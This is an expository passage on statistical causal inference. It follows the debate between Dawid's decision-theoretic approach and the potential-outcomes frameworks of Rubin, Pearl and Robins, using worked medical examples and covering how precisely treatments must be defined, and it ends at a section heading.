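Dawid does not reject every use of counterfactual outcomes. He distinguishes questions about the *effects of causes*, such as "I have a headache. Will it help if I take aspirin?", from questions about the *causes of effects*, such as "My headache has gone. Is it because I took aspirin?"

Whether aspirin will help is a hypothetical question. In the running example, we use the 49% and the 21% to answer such questions. Dawid complained to Vovk and Shafer about a conference called "Counterfactual prediction" that dealt only with hypothetical questions. He answers them with the decision-theoretic approach, which compares the distributions of outcomes under different interventions.

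A trial doesn't settle whether the aspirin was the reason, because that is a counterfactual question. Dawid granted in 2000 that counterfactuals are relevant here, but warned that some ambiguity may remain even when there is no statistical uncertainty. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) still treats the two as distinct problem areas and describes the second as asking whether exposure and outcome are causally linked in an individual case. In the 2023 interview Dawid said that nobody has a good handle on this problem and that he had not been able to escape counterfactuals in dealing with it, "which annoys me".

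That concession is hard to reconcile with the idea that counterfactual outcomes are nonsense, because the question about the vanished headache would then be nonsense too. Pearl made this objection in 2000, arguing that Dawid could not consistently call the question valid and important while also calling it untestable.

### Pearl's defence of unobservable terms

Pearl argues that counterfactuals are shorthand for predictions from scientific laws. His example is Ohm's law, which states that the voltage across a resistor is proportional to the current. If a current of 2 amperes gives 10 volts, 3 amperes would have given 15. Nobody can pass both currents through the resistor at once, yet the law is as testable as any in physics. Comparing the currents at different times works because a resistor behaves the same way from one minute to the next. Holland's assumption of stability over time says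 the same of a patient, but it is much harder to defend there.

Pearl also argues that some assumptions about counterfactual outcomes can be tested. He points out that comparing a trial with data from ordinary practice can show that monotonicity, the assumption that the treatment harms nobody, is false. Suppose that, in the running example, 55% of similar patients recover when they choose for themselves whether to take the treatment. If the treatment harmed nobody, everyone who recovers in practice would also recover with treatment, but the trial shows that only 49% would recover with treatment. So at least 6% of patients must recover only if untreated. Dawid's statement that one can never assess any modelling assumption about counterfactuals is therefore too strong.

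Pearl also argues that an untestable assumption does no harm if the conclusion that depends on it has no practical consequences, and that if the conclusion does have consequences, they can be used to test the assumption. The second claim doesn't hold in general. Suppose one doctor believes the treatment harms 21% of patients and withholds it, while another believes it harms nobody and prescribes it. Their beliefs have large consequences, since 21% of the first doctor's patients recover and 49% of the second's, but these rates are the same whichever belief is true, so they can't show which doctor is right.

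To answer the question about the vanished headache, Pearl proposes an experiment with repeated headaches. If aspirin helped certain people, they should benefit more often than average the next time, provided that their characteristics do not change. This works for someone who always recovers with aspirin and never without it. But someone might recover from 49% of her headaches with aspirin and from 21% without it. Her records would give only the margins of a table like the one for the whole population, with headaches in place of patients, and the same cell would remain undetermined. The method also cannot be used for outcomes that happen only once, such as death.

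In his broadest argument, Pearl reads Jeffreys's law as a requirement of *identifiability*, meaning that models which fit the past data equally well should agree about future observations. This limits the questions one may ask but not the terms a theory may use to answer them. In his terms, a "pragmatic empiricist" insists on testable questions but chooses theories freely, while a "dogmatic empiricist" wants every term in the theory to be testable and would have to give up negative numbers.

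Pearl compares Dawid to the Babylonian astronomers. The Babylonians made more accurate astronomical predictions than the Greeks, but the Greek Eratosthenes measured the radius of the earth, which Pearl credits to the Greeks' willingness to speculate about what they could not see. Pearl grants that researchers could have derived the main results of causal inference, such as the rules for choosing which covariates to adjust for, without counterfactuals, but he observes that they did not.

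In his rejoinder, which Liu quotes, Dawid replied that the models he criticises have untestable as well as testable implications, and that it is "all too easy" to draw inferences from them that depend on arbitrary choices. He also did not feel that the counterfactual approach had yet brought the benefits its defenders claimed. In 2004 Dawid acknowledged much valuable work in the field, but credited it to sound intuition that had succeeded despite a cumbersome framework.

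The same 2004 paper accepts part of what Pearl wanted. Dawid allows a theory to contain terms that refer to nothing observable, and says that they can simplify the mathematics, as long as researchers treat only statements about observable quantities as meaningful results. The remaining disagreement is largely about how to avoid untestable questions. Pearl trusts mathematics to filter them out, while Dawid thinks that even researchers with good intuition will sometimes fail to notice when they are asking one.

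### Positivism, prediction and the word "counterfactual"

Casella and Schwartz identified the philosophy behind Dawid's article with logical positivism, the doctrine that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by logic or mathematics or if observation could verify or falsify it. In the passages that Liu quotes, they called the doctrine rigid and unworkable and pointed out that philosophers had abandoned it after 1950. Dawid answered that he hoped readers would judge his arguments on their merits and not by fashion.

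It is partly fair to call Dawid a positivist. In 2004 he named Karl Popper and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti as his inspirations, and he described de Finetti's outlook as extreme positivist. But a person can reject positivism and still refuse to act on a number that depends on an arbitrary choice.

Shafer went further than Dawid. Liu reports that in 2000 Shafer summed up Dawid's theme as de Finetti's criterion, under which one may assign probabilities to a quantity only if someone could in principle observe it. In his 2001 comment, Shafer describes causation entirely through predictions made before the treatment is chosen. Suppose the best possible prediction gives a patient a 21% chance of recovery without treatment, and she then takes the treatment. Shafer holds that the question whether she would have recovered without it has no answer, while Dawid treats the question as legitimate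 but partly undecidable. Shafer still allowed counterfactual variables as a mathematical convenience.

Rubin objects to the word "counterfactual" and has avoided it for years as a name for potential outcomes, because none of them contradicts any fact before treatment and some of them are facts afterwards. This is a good reason for careful terminology, but it doesn't answer Dawid's argument, because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, either before or after treatment.

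Rubin comes closer to answering Dawid in his remark to Li and Mealli that potential outcomes are a device for causal inference, not fixed quantities in people. If they are only a device, the table no longer implies that Anna's outcome was fixed in advance. But a claim such as "the treatment harms 15% of patients" then needs another interpretation, since there are no fixed pairs of outcomes to count. According to Liu, even Rubin and his supporters do not dispute that Dawid's concerns are legitimate.

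In a 1958 book on experiments, Cox had defined treatment effects by comparing a unit's potential outcomes. Robins and Greenland argued that Dawid had considered only ideal randomised trials, and that researchers cannot avoid counterfactuals or their logical equivalents in observational studies or when patients don't take the treatment assigned to them.

In *Two Objections to the Potential Outcomes Framework of Causality*, Elwert answers the complaint about unobservable quantities by arguing that the framework is a lesson in humility, because it shows how much of science has to rely on quantities nobody observes.

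### Meaningless, or only unreliable?

No trial can settle the dispute between A, B and C. One might infer that nobody should rely on a particular value of the correlation without defending the assumption behind it or, more strongly, that no true value exists. The participants largely agree on the first point, and Pearl wrote that causal analysts would welcome a safeguard for identifiability. Dawid's language often goes further. In 2004 he called some statements in the potential-outcome literature "fundamentally metaphysical", and he has called Rubin's table of potential outcomes a "metaphysical array".

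*A First Course in Causal Inference* replies that Dawid is right about the joint distribution but wrong about the marginal distributions. A table in which 60% of patients recover with treatment is false if a large trial finds 49%, so the table has testable consequences. Dawid accepts this, since he grants that Y(1) and Y(0) are each meaningful separately. The disagreement is therefore only about statements that involve both.

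Concluding that a quantity is meaningless because no trial can identify it requires assuming that a statement has content only if some observation could count against it. Suppose someone shakes a die in a closed box and burns the box unopened. Some face was up, though nobody will ever know which. Dawid could answer that somebody could have opened the box, whereas nobody could have seen Anna both with and without the drug.

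A closer comparison is a match that someone soaks and throws away. Nobody can now find out whether it would have lit if struck dry, but most people would say yes, because the other matches in the box lit and the chemistry is well understood. The state of the match and a law about matches in that state determine the answer. If patients are like matches, a treated patient has a definite outcome that she would have had without treatment, and the joint distribution of outcomes with and without treatment exists even though no trial reveals it. But if chance intervenes between treatment and outcome, she may have no definite untreated outcome. The charge of meaninglessness therefore holds only if the objection about fatalism succeeds, because the failure of identification does not establish it alone.

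Evidence can also constrain the joint distribution without determining it. In the blood-test example of the previous section, the trial rules out any share harmed below 12% but cannot distinguish 13% from 20%. It would be odd if a claim about the share harmed were meaningful below 12% but meaningless above it. It is simpler to think that the share has a value and the evidence only narrows its range.

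Dawid could reply that the claim about harm has no empirical content beyond what it implies for recovery rates in the two groups, so a researcher may as well report the rates. No data could refute this reply, because both sides agree about the rates.

Researchers who consider the share harmed meaningless have no reason to look for assumptions that would narrow its range, but those who consider it merely uncertain will look for them, as Wu and Mao did with their chemotherapy trials, and report how much the answer changes when the assumptions fail. An analyst who instead publishes a single figure for benefit or harm is open to Dawid's complaint to Vovk and Shafer: "you're just getting out some arbitrary assumptions you put in".

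## Can causal effects be estimated without counterfactual outcomes?

Someone who refuses to use counterfactual outcomes still has to explain how a patient should choose a treatment and which data should inform the choice. Dawid's decision-theoretic approach treats the choice as an ordinary decision under uncertainty and requires only the distribution of outcomes under each action the patient could take.

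### Choosing between two distributions

Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, describes a person who has a headache and is thinking of taking two aspirins. Whether she takes them is her choice, so it has no probability. She has one probability distribution for how long the headache will last if she takes them and another if she does not. She assigns a loss to each possible duration and chooses the action with the smaller expected loss.

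The method works equally well with utilities, which measure how good an outcome is. The better option is then the one with the higher expected utility. In the running example, suppose that recovery is worth 100 points to a patient and that the treatment's side effects lower her utility by 10. Treatment has an expected utility of 0.49 × 100 − 10 = 39 points and no treatment has 0.21 × 100 = 21, so she should take the treatment. If the side effects lowered her utility by 30 points, the expected utilities would be 19 and 21, and she should refuse.

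The 49% and the 21% are the only facts about recovery in this calculation, so statisticians A, B and C from the previous section would give a new patient the same advice, even though they disagree about the correlation between a person's two outcomes. If the patient is unsure about the two recovery rates, she needs a separate probability distribution for each. Dawid (2020) points out in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* that any dependence between the rates makes no difference to her decision.

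She can learn the rates from people whose headaches she has no reason to distinguish from her own, whom Dawid calls *exchangeable* with her. A trial that enrolled only men aged 25 to 49 with mild headaches may be of little use to a 20-year-old woman with a severe one. She could also use her own past headaches, which might give a different and more relevant distribution. Dawid concludes that there is no single objective distribution for her to find.

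### From ordinary practice to an intervention

Often the only data come from ordinary practice, where patients and doctors choose the treatment. Dawid distinguishes such data from data on imposed treatments with a *regime indicator*, F, which records how the treatment came about:

- F = 1: someone imposes the treatment.
- F = 0: someone withholds it.
- F = ∅: nobody intervenes, and patients and doctors choose as usual.

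F is not a random variable, because whoever sets up the situation decides its value. X is still the treatment that a patient receives, and Y is her outcome. Records from ordinary practice show what happens to an intervened-on patient if

Y ⊥ F | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". The formula means that a patient's chance of recovery under a particular treatment is the same whether she chose the treatment or someone imposed it. If 49% of the patients who chose the treatment recover, 49% will also recover when a doctor imposes it on everyone. The average effect is then the difference in recovery rates between the patients who took the treatment and those who did not.

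The condition often fails. Suppose that evening headaches last longer than morning ones, and that people take aspirin mostly for evening headaches:

| | Share of headaches | People who take aspirin | Gone in an hour with aspirin | Gone in an hour without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 50% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Evening | 50% | 80% | 50% | 30% |

In both rows, aspirin raises the share of headaches gone within an hour by 20 percentage points. But 80% of the headaches people treat are evening ones, so overall 56% of treated headaches are gone within an hour, compared with 54% of untreated ones, a difference of only 2 points.

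The remedy is to assume that the condition holds separately for morning and evening headaches, then average the two results, weighted by their shares in the whole population. If everyone took aspirin, 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65% of headaches would go away, and if nobody did, 45% would. This works only if the time of day captures everything that affects both the choice of aspirin and the length of the headache. Users of potential outcomes make the same adjustment under the same assumption.

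### Robins and Greenland's objection

Robins and Greenland objected in 2000 that observational studies and "broken experiments", in which some patients do not take their assigned treatment, require "counterfactuals or their logical equivalents". Their view is understandable, because the condition Y ⊥ F | X states that certain distributions agree but does not explain why they should. Researchers usually justify the condition by arguing that those who took the treatment would, without it, have fared the same as those who did not take it. In the framework's notation, this compares E[Y(0) | X = 1] with E[Y(0) | X = 0]. The first is an average of counterfactual outcomes, and a theory that contains only X, Y and F has no term for it.

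### The treatment a patient would choose

Dawid's 2020 theory adds such a term. The *intention-to-treat variable*, X\*, is the treatment that a patient would receive, by her own choice or her doctor's, if nobody intervened. (This is different from the "intention-to-treat analysis" of medical statistics, which compares patients according to the group they were randomly assigned to.) X equals X\* unless someone intervenes, in which case X is the treatment imposed and X\* is still the treatment the patient would otherwise have received.

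Two assumptions connect the regimes. An intention forms before anyone intervenes, so X\* has the same distribution in every regime. And among patients who would have received treatment x anyway, imposing x leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged. Dawid calls this second assumption *distributional consistency*:

P(Y | X\* = x, F = x) = P(Y | X = x, F = ∅)

It is weaker than the consistency assumption Y = Y(X), because it equates two distributions rather than each individual's outcomes. He weakens SUTVA in the same way, so that it requires only that one patient's treatment not affect the distribution of another's outcome.

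Suppose that 21% of patients recover in the untreated arm of a trial. In ordinary practice, 60% of similar patients choose the treatment, and 30% of the rest recover. What share of those who choose the treatment would recover without it?

1. The lottery takes no account of intentions, so the untreated arm also contains 60% choosers and 40% non-choosers.
2. By distributional consistency, the non-choosers in that arm recover at the rate they show in ordinary practice, which is 30%.
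3. Let q be the recovery rate of the choosers in that arm. Then 0.21 = 0.60 × q + 0.40 × 0.30.
4. Therefore q = 0.09 / 0.60 = 15%.

If 49% recover in the treated arm, and 65% of the choosers recover in ordinary practice, the same method fills in the rest:

| | Share of patients | Recovery with treatment | Recovery without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose treatment | 60% | 65% | 15% | +50 points |
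| Would not choose it | 40% | 25% | 30% | −5 points |
| All patients | 100% | 49% | 21% | +28 points |

The *effect of treatment on the treated* is the average effect among people who choose the treatment, here 50 points. Directly comparing people who do and don't choose it in ordinary practice would give 65% − 30% = 35 points, which differs from both this effect and the overall average effect of 28 points.

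The calculation never pairs a patient's treated and untreated outcomes, so it does not use their joint distribution. The 15% is not strictly counterfactual either, because researchers could observe it directly in a trial by asking every patient for her preference before the lottery and following those who chose treatment but ended up in the untreated arm. Dawid admits that combining X\* = 1 with F = 0 looks like counterfactual reasoning, but he argues that the question is only hypothetical because the patient has not yet had any treatment.

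The variable also explains why Y ⊥ F | X can hold. If a patient's intention reveals nothing about how she would respond to an imposed treatment, a condition known as *ignorability*, then the patients who chose the treatment recover at the same rate as all patients would if someone imposed it. The condition fails in the table because the patients who chose treatment are ones who do badly without it. You could not learn this from records of ordinary practice alone, because everyone in them receives what she intended. Dawid therefore wants an argument for ignorability from outside the data, and the best one is that the choice was made by lottery.

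The same arithmetic works for broken experiments, in which some patients don't follow their assigned treatment. Suppose a trial offers the drug to half its patients, and the other half cannot get it. Of those offered the drug, 60% take it. Among these, 65% recover, compared with 30% of those who refuse. Overall, 51% of the offered group recover, compared with 21% of the other group. If the offer affects recovery only through the drug, the whole 30-point gain comes from the 60% who take it, so the drug raises their recovery rate by 30 / 0.6, which is again 50 points.

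The trial does not show what the drug would do for the refusers. If they were forced to take it, anywhere from none to all of them might recover, so the average effect for everyone lies between 18 and 58 percentage points. Dawid accepted bounds of this kind in 2000. Pearl replied that the patients who would produce the extreme values behave deterministically, an idea Dawid had rejected as fatalistic. But the bounds require only that a recovery rate lie between 0 and 100%. Pearl himself suggested that cautious statisticians could regard the deterministic models as limits of ordinary probabilistic ones, much as irrational numbers are limits of rational ones.

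Older methods had the most difficulty with treatments given in sequence. Robins's *g-computation formula* of 1986 handles them with potential outcomes, and Dawid derives the same formula from regime indicators. Suppose that 70% of patients improve within a week of a first drug. Under a second drug, 80% of the improved patients recover and 40% of the others. The formula gives 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% as the recovery rate if someone imposed both drugs. For this to be correct, the choice of the first drug must be independent of the patient's characteristics, and the choice of the second must be ignorable given what happened before it. Dawid's derivation shows that estimating such effects from data from ordinary practice does not require potential outcomes.

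Whether this refutes Robins and Greenland depends on what counts as a "logical equivalent". X\* plays the same role as the conditioning event in E[Y(0) | X = 1], and the 15% is that quantity in different notation. Robins and Greenland were right that the variables X and Y are not enough, but wrong if they meant that Dawid would need two coexisting outcomes for each patient.

### A larger commitment, or a change of notation?

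Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality*, welcome the intention-to-treat variable as a marked advance. They also think it makes "stronger ontological commitments", because the theory must now assume there is a fact about what treatment a patient would have received, even when someone has overridden it.

Richardson and Robins argue that the theory needs the variable X\*. In their example, a manufacturer finds that people who take its dietary supplement have lower cholesterol, perhaps only because they live more healthily. It hires a company to confirm the result in a trial and tells it that further business depends on success. The company rigs the measuring software so that the trial agrees with the earlier study. The condition Y ⊥ F | X now holds, but only because of the fraud. Richardson and Robins say the theory can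 distinguish this coincidence from a real absence of confounding only if it includes X\*, because a person's intention to take the supplement still predicts her cholesterol within the trial.

Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, answers that F stands for particular interventions, which a researcher must describe carefully. The earlier study would predict the cholesterol reading of someone about to enter the rigged trial. The intervention is different for someone who plans to take the supplement at home, and there the condition fails. This answer separates the two cases in the description of F and not in the formula, so Richardson and Robins's version is more useful to a reader who has only the formula.

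Dawid also denies that the variable is needed for the effect of treatment on the treated. One alternative is to imagine offering the treatment to a population that has never had it, and to divide the overall improvement in recovery by the share who take it up. In the example, recovery rises from 21% to 51%, and dividing this 30-point gain by the 60% who take up the treatment again gives an effect of 50 points.

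Richardson and Robins argue that if X\* already has its value before anyone chooses a regime, it is the same variable in every regime. They ask why the outcomes under both treatments should not then go into one probability model as well. Dawid replies that a model of a coin with unknown bias has one toss result with many possible distributions, and no one invents a separate toss for each possible bias and asks how the tosses are jointly distributed. The intention X\* also comes before the intervention and the outcome after it, which is a reason to treat them differently.

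### Single-world intervention graphs

The two theories match. Richardson and Robins had developed *single-world intervention graphs* in 2013 to combine potential outcomes with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To build one, a researcher splits the treatment into two halves. One half represents the treatment the patient would naturally take and keeps the arrows that point into the treatment. The other represents the value x that someone imposes and keeps the arrows that point out of the treatment. The outcome is relabeled Y(x).

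Suppose that general health affects both who takes a drug and who recovers. After the split, health still has arrows to both the natural treatment and Y(x), so the two are associated and there is confounding. If health did not affect the choice of drug, nothing would link the natural treatment to Y(x), and the graph would imply that they are independent. The graph for x = 1 contains Y(1) and the graph for x = 0 contains Y(0), but no graph contains both, which is why the graphs are called "single-world".

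Richardson and Robins recast Dawid's theory by keeping X\* and dropping X, which X\* and F determine anyway. What remains is the same graph with different labels:

| Quantity | With potential outcomes | With regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate if everyone receives x | P(Y(x) = 1) | P(Y = 1 given F = x) |
| Recovery rate of the choosers if untreated | P(Y(0) = 1 given X\* = 1) | P(Y = 1 given X\* = 1, F = 0) |
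| No confounding | Y(x) ⊥ X\* for each x | Y ⊥ X\* given F = x, for each x |
| Share who recover only if treated | P(Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0) | no counterpart |

They also show that their own results need only distributional consistency, although users of potential outcomes normally assume consistency for each individual. Their version requires fewer conditions than Dawid's. It needs one for each variable, so a problem with five variables, two of them treatments, requires five conditions instead of nine.

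Dawid's proofs for several treatments assumed that the regime indicators were independent of one another. Richardson and Robins showed that this can fail when an earlier choice limits a later one, for instance when a surgeon can remove only the stitches from the operation that took place. They also showed that his conclusions hold under a weaker condition. Dawid accepted the correction, supplied steps missing from their proofs, and agreed that the theories are "essentially isomorphic", with the same structure under different names. He would still drop X\* after using it to justify ignorability, because he finds the remaining model cleaner.

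### Shpitser's comment

The computer scientist Ilya Shpitser raises a different worry in *Comment on: "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"* (2022). He observes that much research aims to establish a scientific relationship and supports decisions only indirectly, as part of a large body of studies, and he finds it unclear what a theory of assisted decision-making adds to such work. In his response to Shpitser, *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2022), Dawid calls this a fair point but says it applies equally to the rival frameworks. He adds that F can stand for any change of context, such as the move from a trial to the wider population, so the theory also covers whether a finding carries over.

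Shpitser also asked why the approach relies on graphs. Dawid answered that it relies instead on statements of conditional independence, which researchers can manipulate by algebra, and that some of these have no corresponding graph.

What Shpitser likes is that the theory lets a researcher define interventions on some variables only. His test case is the *front-door* problem. Suppose that a drug helps only by lowering blood pressure, and that sicker patients take it more often, but nobody has measured how sick they are. Sickness affects blood pressure only by way of the drug. Ordinary practice yields these data:

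| | Share of patients | Pressure falls | Recovery if it falls | Recovery if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the drug | 50% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Do not take it | 50% | 20% | 70% | 50% |

The drug raises recovery by 12 percentage points, although it looks harmful because 46% of the takers recover overall, compared with 54% of the others. Averaging each of the last two columns over both groups gives a recovery rate of 60% when pressure falls and 40% when it does not. If everyone took the drug, 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% would recover, and if nobody did, 44% would.

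The usual proof of this formula relies on a hypothetical intervention on blood pressure itself. Shpitser proves it with regimes for the drug alone, using X\* but not the unmeasured sickness. Dawid and the statistician Vanessa Didelez prove it using the sickness instead of X\*. Neither proof needs a counterfactual outcome. Shpitser credits Robins with showing that potential outcomes do not require the intervention on blood pressure either, so avoiding it is not a special advantage of Dawid's language.

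Dawid had hoped his theory would reconcile the competing frameworks for causal inference, but Shpitser described it as one appealing approach among many.

### What each language can estimate

The languages of potential outcomes and regimes give the same answer about the effect of an intervention from the same data, under assumptions that translate into each other. This holds for average effects, the effect on the treated, adjustment for covariates, sequences of treatments and the front-door formula. The choice between them is largely a matter of convenience. Someone who thinks in terms of what each patient would have done may find ignorability easier to judge with potential outcomes, while regimes make it harder to accidentally make an assumption about individuals.

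The decision-theoretic and potential-outcomes languages differ over quantities that depend on how the same person would respond both with and without treatment, such as the share of patients who recover only if treated. Under an assumption such as monotonicity, a user of potential outcomes would put this share at 28%, but the decision-theoretic approach cannot express it even with that assumption. Dawid regards such quantities as irrelevant to predicting what a treatment will do, and accepts a need for potential outcomes only in questions about the causes of effects.

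The difference also affects common practice in broken experiments. Suppose 60% of the patients offered the drug take it, and 20% of the control patients now obtain it elsewhere. Researchers often divide the difference in recovery between the arms by the 40-point difference in uptake and interpret the result as the average effect on *compliers*, the patients who would take the drug if offered it but not otherwise.

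That interpretation pairs what one patient would do under two different offers, and it assumes that no patient would do the opposite of what the offer encourages. With regimes, one can calculate the same ratio and put bounds on the average effect for everybody, but a single intention-to-treat variable cannot show which patients are compliers. A doctor cannot always identify them either, because a control patient who goes without the drug may be a complier or someone who would have refused it if offered. The doctor therefore cannot tell whether an estimate for compliers applies to that patient.

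## How precisely must a treatment be described?

Potential outcomes and regimes are both only as clear as the description of the treatment x. Rubin and Robins object to loose descriptions because Y(x) has no definite value if x can come about in several ways that lead to different outcomes.

Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference: What If*, give the example of Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between his 35th birthday and the age of 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he has a fatal heart attack at 49. If he gains it by eating more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50. A table of potential outcomes has one cell for "gains 20 kilograms", but these two cases would put different values in it. Taking a weight-loss pill avoids this problem because it can be described without mentioning diet or exercise.

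### Three ways to lose weight

Suppose that in two countries, 10% of obese people would die within ten years if they stayed obese. Some reach a normal weight by exercising, having surgery, or taking up smoking, which reduces their appetite. Suppose also that chance alone decides who loses weight and how, so there is no confounding.

| Way of reaching normal weight | Deaths within ten years | Share in country A | Share in country B |
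|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 5% | 60% | 20% |
| Surgery | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| Smoking | 15% | 20% | 60% |

A study that records only people's weight finds these death rates among those who reached a normal weight:

Country A: 0.6 × 5% + 0.2 × 8% + 0.2 × 15% = 7.6%

Country B: 0.2 × 5% + 0.2 × 8% + 0.6 × 15% = 11.6%

Losing weight appears to prevent 2.4 deaths per 100 people in country A and to cause 1.6 in country B. Larger studies would give the same two answers. The results differ even though each method of losing weight (exercise, surgery or smoking) has the same effect in both countries. This is because each study estimates an average of the three effects, weighted by how common each method is among the people who lost weight. A doctor who prescribes exercise should expect it to prevent 5 deaths per 100 people, a figure that neither study reports.

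The mixture can also create false differences between groups. If women in country A lose weight mostly by exercising and men mostly by smoking, losing weight will seem to help women and harm men. In *Versions of Treatment*, a set of slides for sociologists, Lundberg (2019) warns that people who seem to respond differently to a treatment may have received different treatments. Sociologists' categories often cause this. For example, defining "overwork" as more than 50 hours a week groups people who work 51 hours with people who work 90.

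Randomisation does not remove the problem. Hernán and Robins describe two randomised trials of an operation, with identical patients and the same protocol, which did not specify which surgeon operates on whom. In one trial the experienced surgeons took the high-risk patients, and almost nobody died. In the other, nobody matched surgeons to patients, and many high-risk patients died. Suppose that half the patients are at high risk, half the surgeons are inexperienced, and the operation is dangerous only when an inexperienced surgeon operates on a high-risk patient, in which case 40% of patients die. Then nobody dies in the first trial, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 40% = 10% of patients die in the second. Confounding cannot explain the difference, because both trials randomised treatment.

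Transplant medicine has a similar problem. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* (2026) points out that donated livers differ in quality, so survival after a transplant can depend on which liver the patient gets. Survival without a transplant has only one version, so the ambiguity affects only one side of the comparison.

Rubin raised the objection in a comment on "Principles of research", an article by the American statistician Jerome Cornfield. Rubin argued that SUTVA, which rules out versions of a treatment with different effects, is implausible when an intervention is amorphous. "Reaching a normal weight" is amorphous, while "an hour of brisk walking a day" is much less so.

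### "No causation without manipulation"

Holland's 1986 article turns this worry about vaguely described treatments into a rule about what can count as a cause, "no causation without manipulation". An experimenter has to decide how to impose a treatment, and that decision supplies the missing description. Nobody can make that decision for something that could not be imposed even in principle, so its description stays incomplete.

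Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* explains Holland's distinction between treatments and attributes. A treatment, such as a drug, a diet or a course of education, exists apart from the person who receives it, and an experimenter can give it or withhold it. An attribute, such as race or sex, is part of what the person is, and nobody could change it without changing much else about the person. Holland held that only treatments can be causes, so on his view a study may report that women earn less than men, but it cannot report the effect of being a woman.

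Rubin's "Which ifs have causal answers" (1986), a comment on Holland's article, again used SUTVA to test whether a causal question is well defined. The claim that the women at a firm would have earned more if they had been men could refer to a different chromosome at conception, a boy's upbringing, or a man's name on the job application. These would probably lead to different salaries, so "her salary if she had been a man" has no single value.

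Researchers can still study discrimination. They can send employers the same application under a man's name and a woman's name, and the treatment is then the name. Hernán and Robins make a similar point about obesity. If the outcome is whether an employer who has seen a photograph invites the applicant to an interview, the treatment is obesity as the employer perceives it, and how the applicant gained the weight may not matter. How precisely a treatment must be described can therefore depend on the outcome.

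In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Pearl rejects the slogan "no causation without manipulation" as a dogma that has led to a "cultural prohibition on labeling sex or race as 'causes.'" He considers sex a cause because other things, such as height and hormone levels, respond to it. Hernán and Robins read the slogan more loosely than Holland did. They require the intervention to be sufficiently well defined, but it need not be one that anyone can carry out. They note that scientists considered the effects of genetic variants well enough defined before anyone could alter a gene.

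### Does water kill?

Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, applied the objection to the many studies that had found a strong effect of obesity on mortality. They argued that these studies violate consistency because they do not specify which interventions on body mass index they compare, and different ways of reaching the same index may lead to different outcomes. Hernán still maintains on his web page that the effect of obesity on mortality is not a good scientific question.

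In "Does water kill?" (2016), Hernán asks what makes a causal question clear. His example is the London cholera epidemic of 1854, in which the physician John Snow identified water as the cause of death. Lundberg's slides rebuild the question one detail at a time, and each detail excludes cases in which the answer would be different. "Does drinking water kill?" is narrowed to fresh water, then to a single swig of it, then to a swig from the pump in Broad Street, and then to a swig from that pump between 31 August and 10 September. The next version adds a comparison, "compared with drinking all your water from other pumps", and the last specifies that the drinker gets no rehydration treatment if diarrhoea starts.

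Hernán advises adding detail to the description of a treatment "until no meaningful vagueness remains". The word "meaningful" matters because no description is complete. Researchers studying running should state how long, how often and how hard people run, and what they would otherwise do with the time. They need not state whether people run round the park clockwise, because experts agree that this makes no difference. Hernán and Robins admit that nobody can be certain a description is precise enough, since experts judge this from current knowledge and may be wrong. If leaning to the right while running were found to be harmful, clockwise runners, who lean right as they turn, would turn out to have had a different treatment from anticlockwise runners.

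The more precisely a treatment is described, the fewer people in the data match the description. Hardly anyone runs for exactly 30 minutes a day on flat ground, so a researcher has to pool people who run for 25 to 35 minutes and assume that the difference doesn't matter. Precision also changes the question. Hernán and Robins observe that if we specify the ages at which someone becomes obese and the procedure for changing body weight, we estimate the effect of that procedure rather than the effect of obesity.

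### The case for asking vaguer questions

Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, criticize this way of thinking, which they call the "restricted potential outcomes approach". They argue that it narrows the questions epidemiologists may ask and the evidence they may use, but they do not object to its mathematical tools.

Critics accuse Hernán and Taubman of a double standard. They argue that if "obesity" is too vague because people can lose weight in different ways, then "an hour of strenuous exercise a day" is also too vague, since running, cycling and boxing may affect mortality differently. Running can be divided into sprinting and middle-distance running, sprinting into 100 and 200 metres, and so on without end, so a researcher who had to settle every such distinction first could never ask a causal question.

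A treatment description can always be made more precise, but Hernán and Robins ask only for enough detail that experts expect further detail to make no difference to the outcome. The line between a vague question and a clear one is therefore a matter of judgement, which makes it hard to dismiss a whole field of research because its questions are too vague.

High blood pressure is a better example for the critics. It has several mechanisms, and doctors treat it with drugs that work in different ways, yet lowering it is generally beneficial whichever drug they use. Strictly, this fits Hernán's rule, which allows different versions of a treatment if they lead to the same outcome. But researchers could learn that the versions are interchangeable only by first studying blood pressure as a cause. Similarly, Vandenbroucke and colleagues say doctors accepted cholesterol as a cause of heart disease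 long before statins gave them an effective way to lower it. They argue that researchers often find a cause before they find a way to intervene on it, so a rule that admits only causes open to intervention would delay the search for interventions.

They also use the history of research on smoking. In the 1950s Fisher suggested that an inherited constitution might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer. But lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, far too fast for a change in genes to explain. Time trends alone are weak evidence of causation and don't resemble an experiment, but this one ruled out the main rival explanation.

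The epidemiologist Sharon Schwartz and her co-authors Nicolle Gatto and Ulka Campbell also warned in 2016 that identifying causes, which they regard as a basic task of epidemiology, was at risk of being neglected. Like Vandenbroucke and colleagues, they want to separate whether something causes disease from what a particular intervention would achieve. For example, someone can establish that smoking kills without knowing which programme would persuade people to stop.

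Defenders of the approach replied that the critics had misread it. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2016) write in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* that the ideal is "sufficient specificity", not feasibility, except where a study is meant to guide an imminent policy decision. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) answered in their *Authors' Reply* that they had never called feasibility a logical requirement of the approach, but that its teachers mostly choose feasible interventions as examples. They then asked what an intervention is and what makes one well defined.

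### VanderWeele's definition

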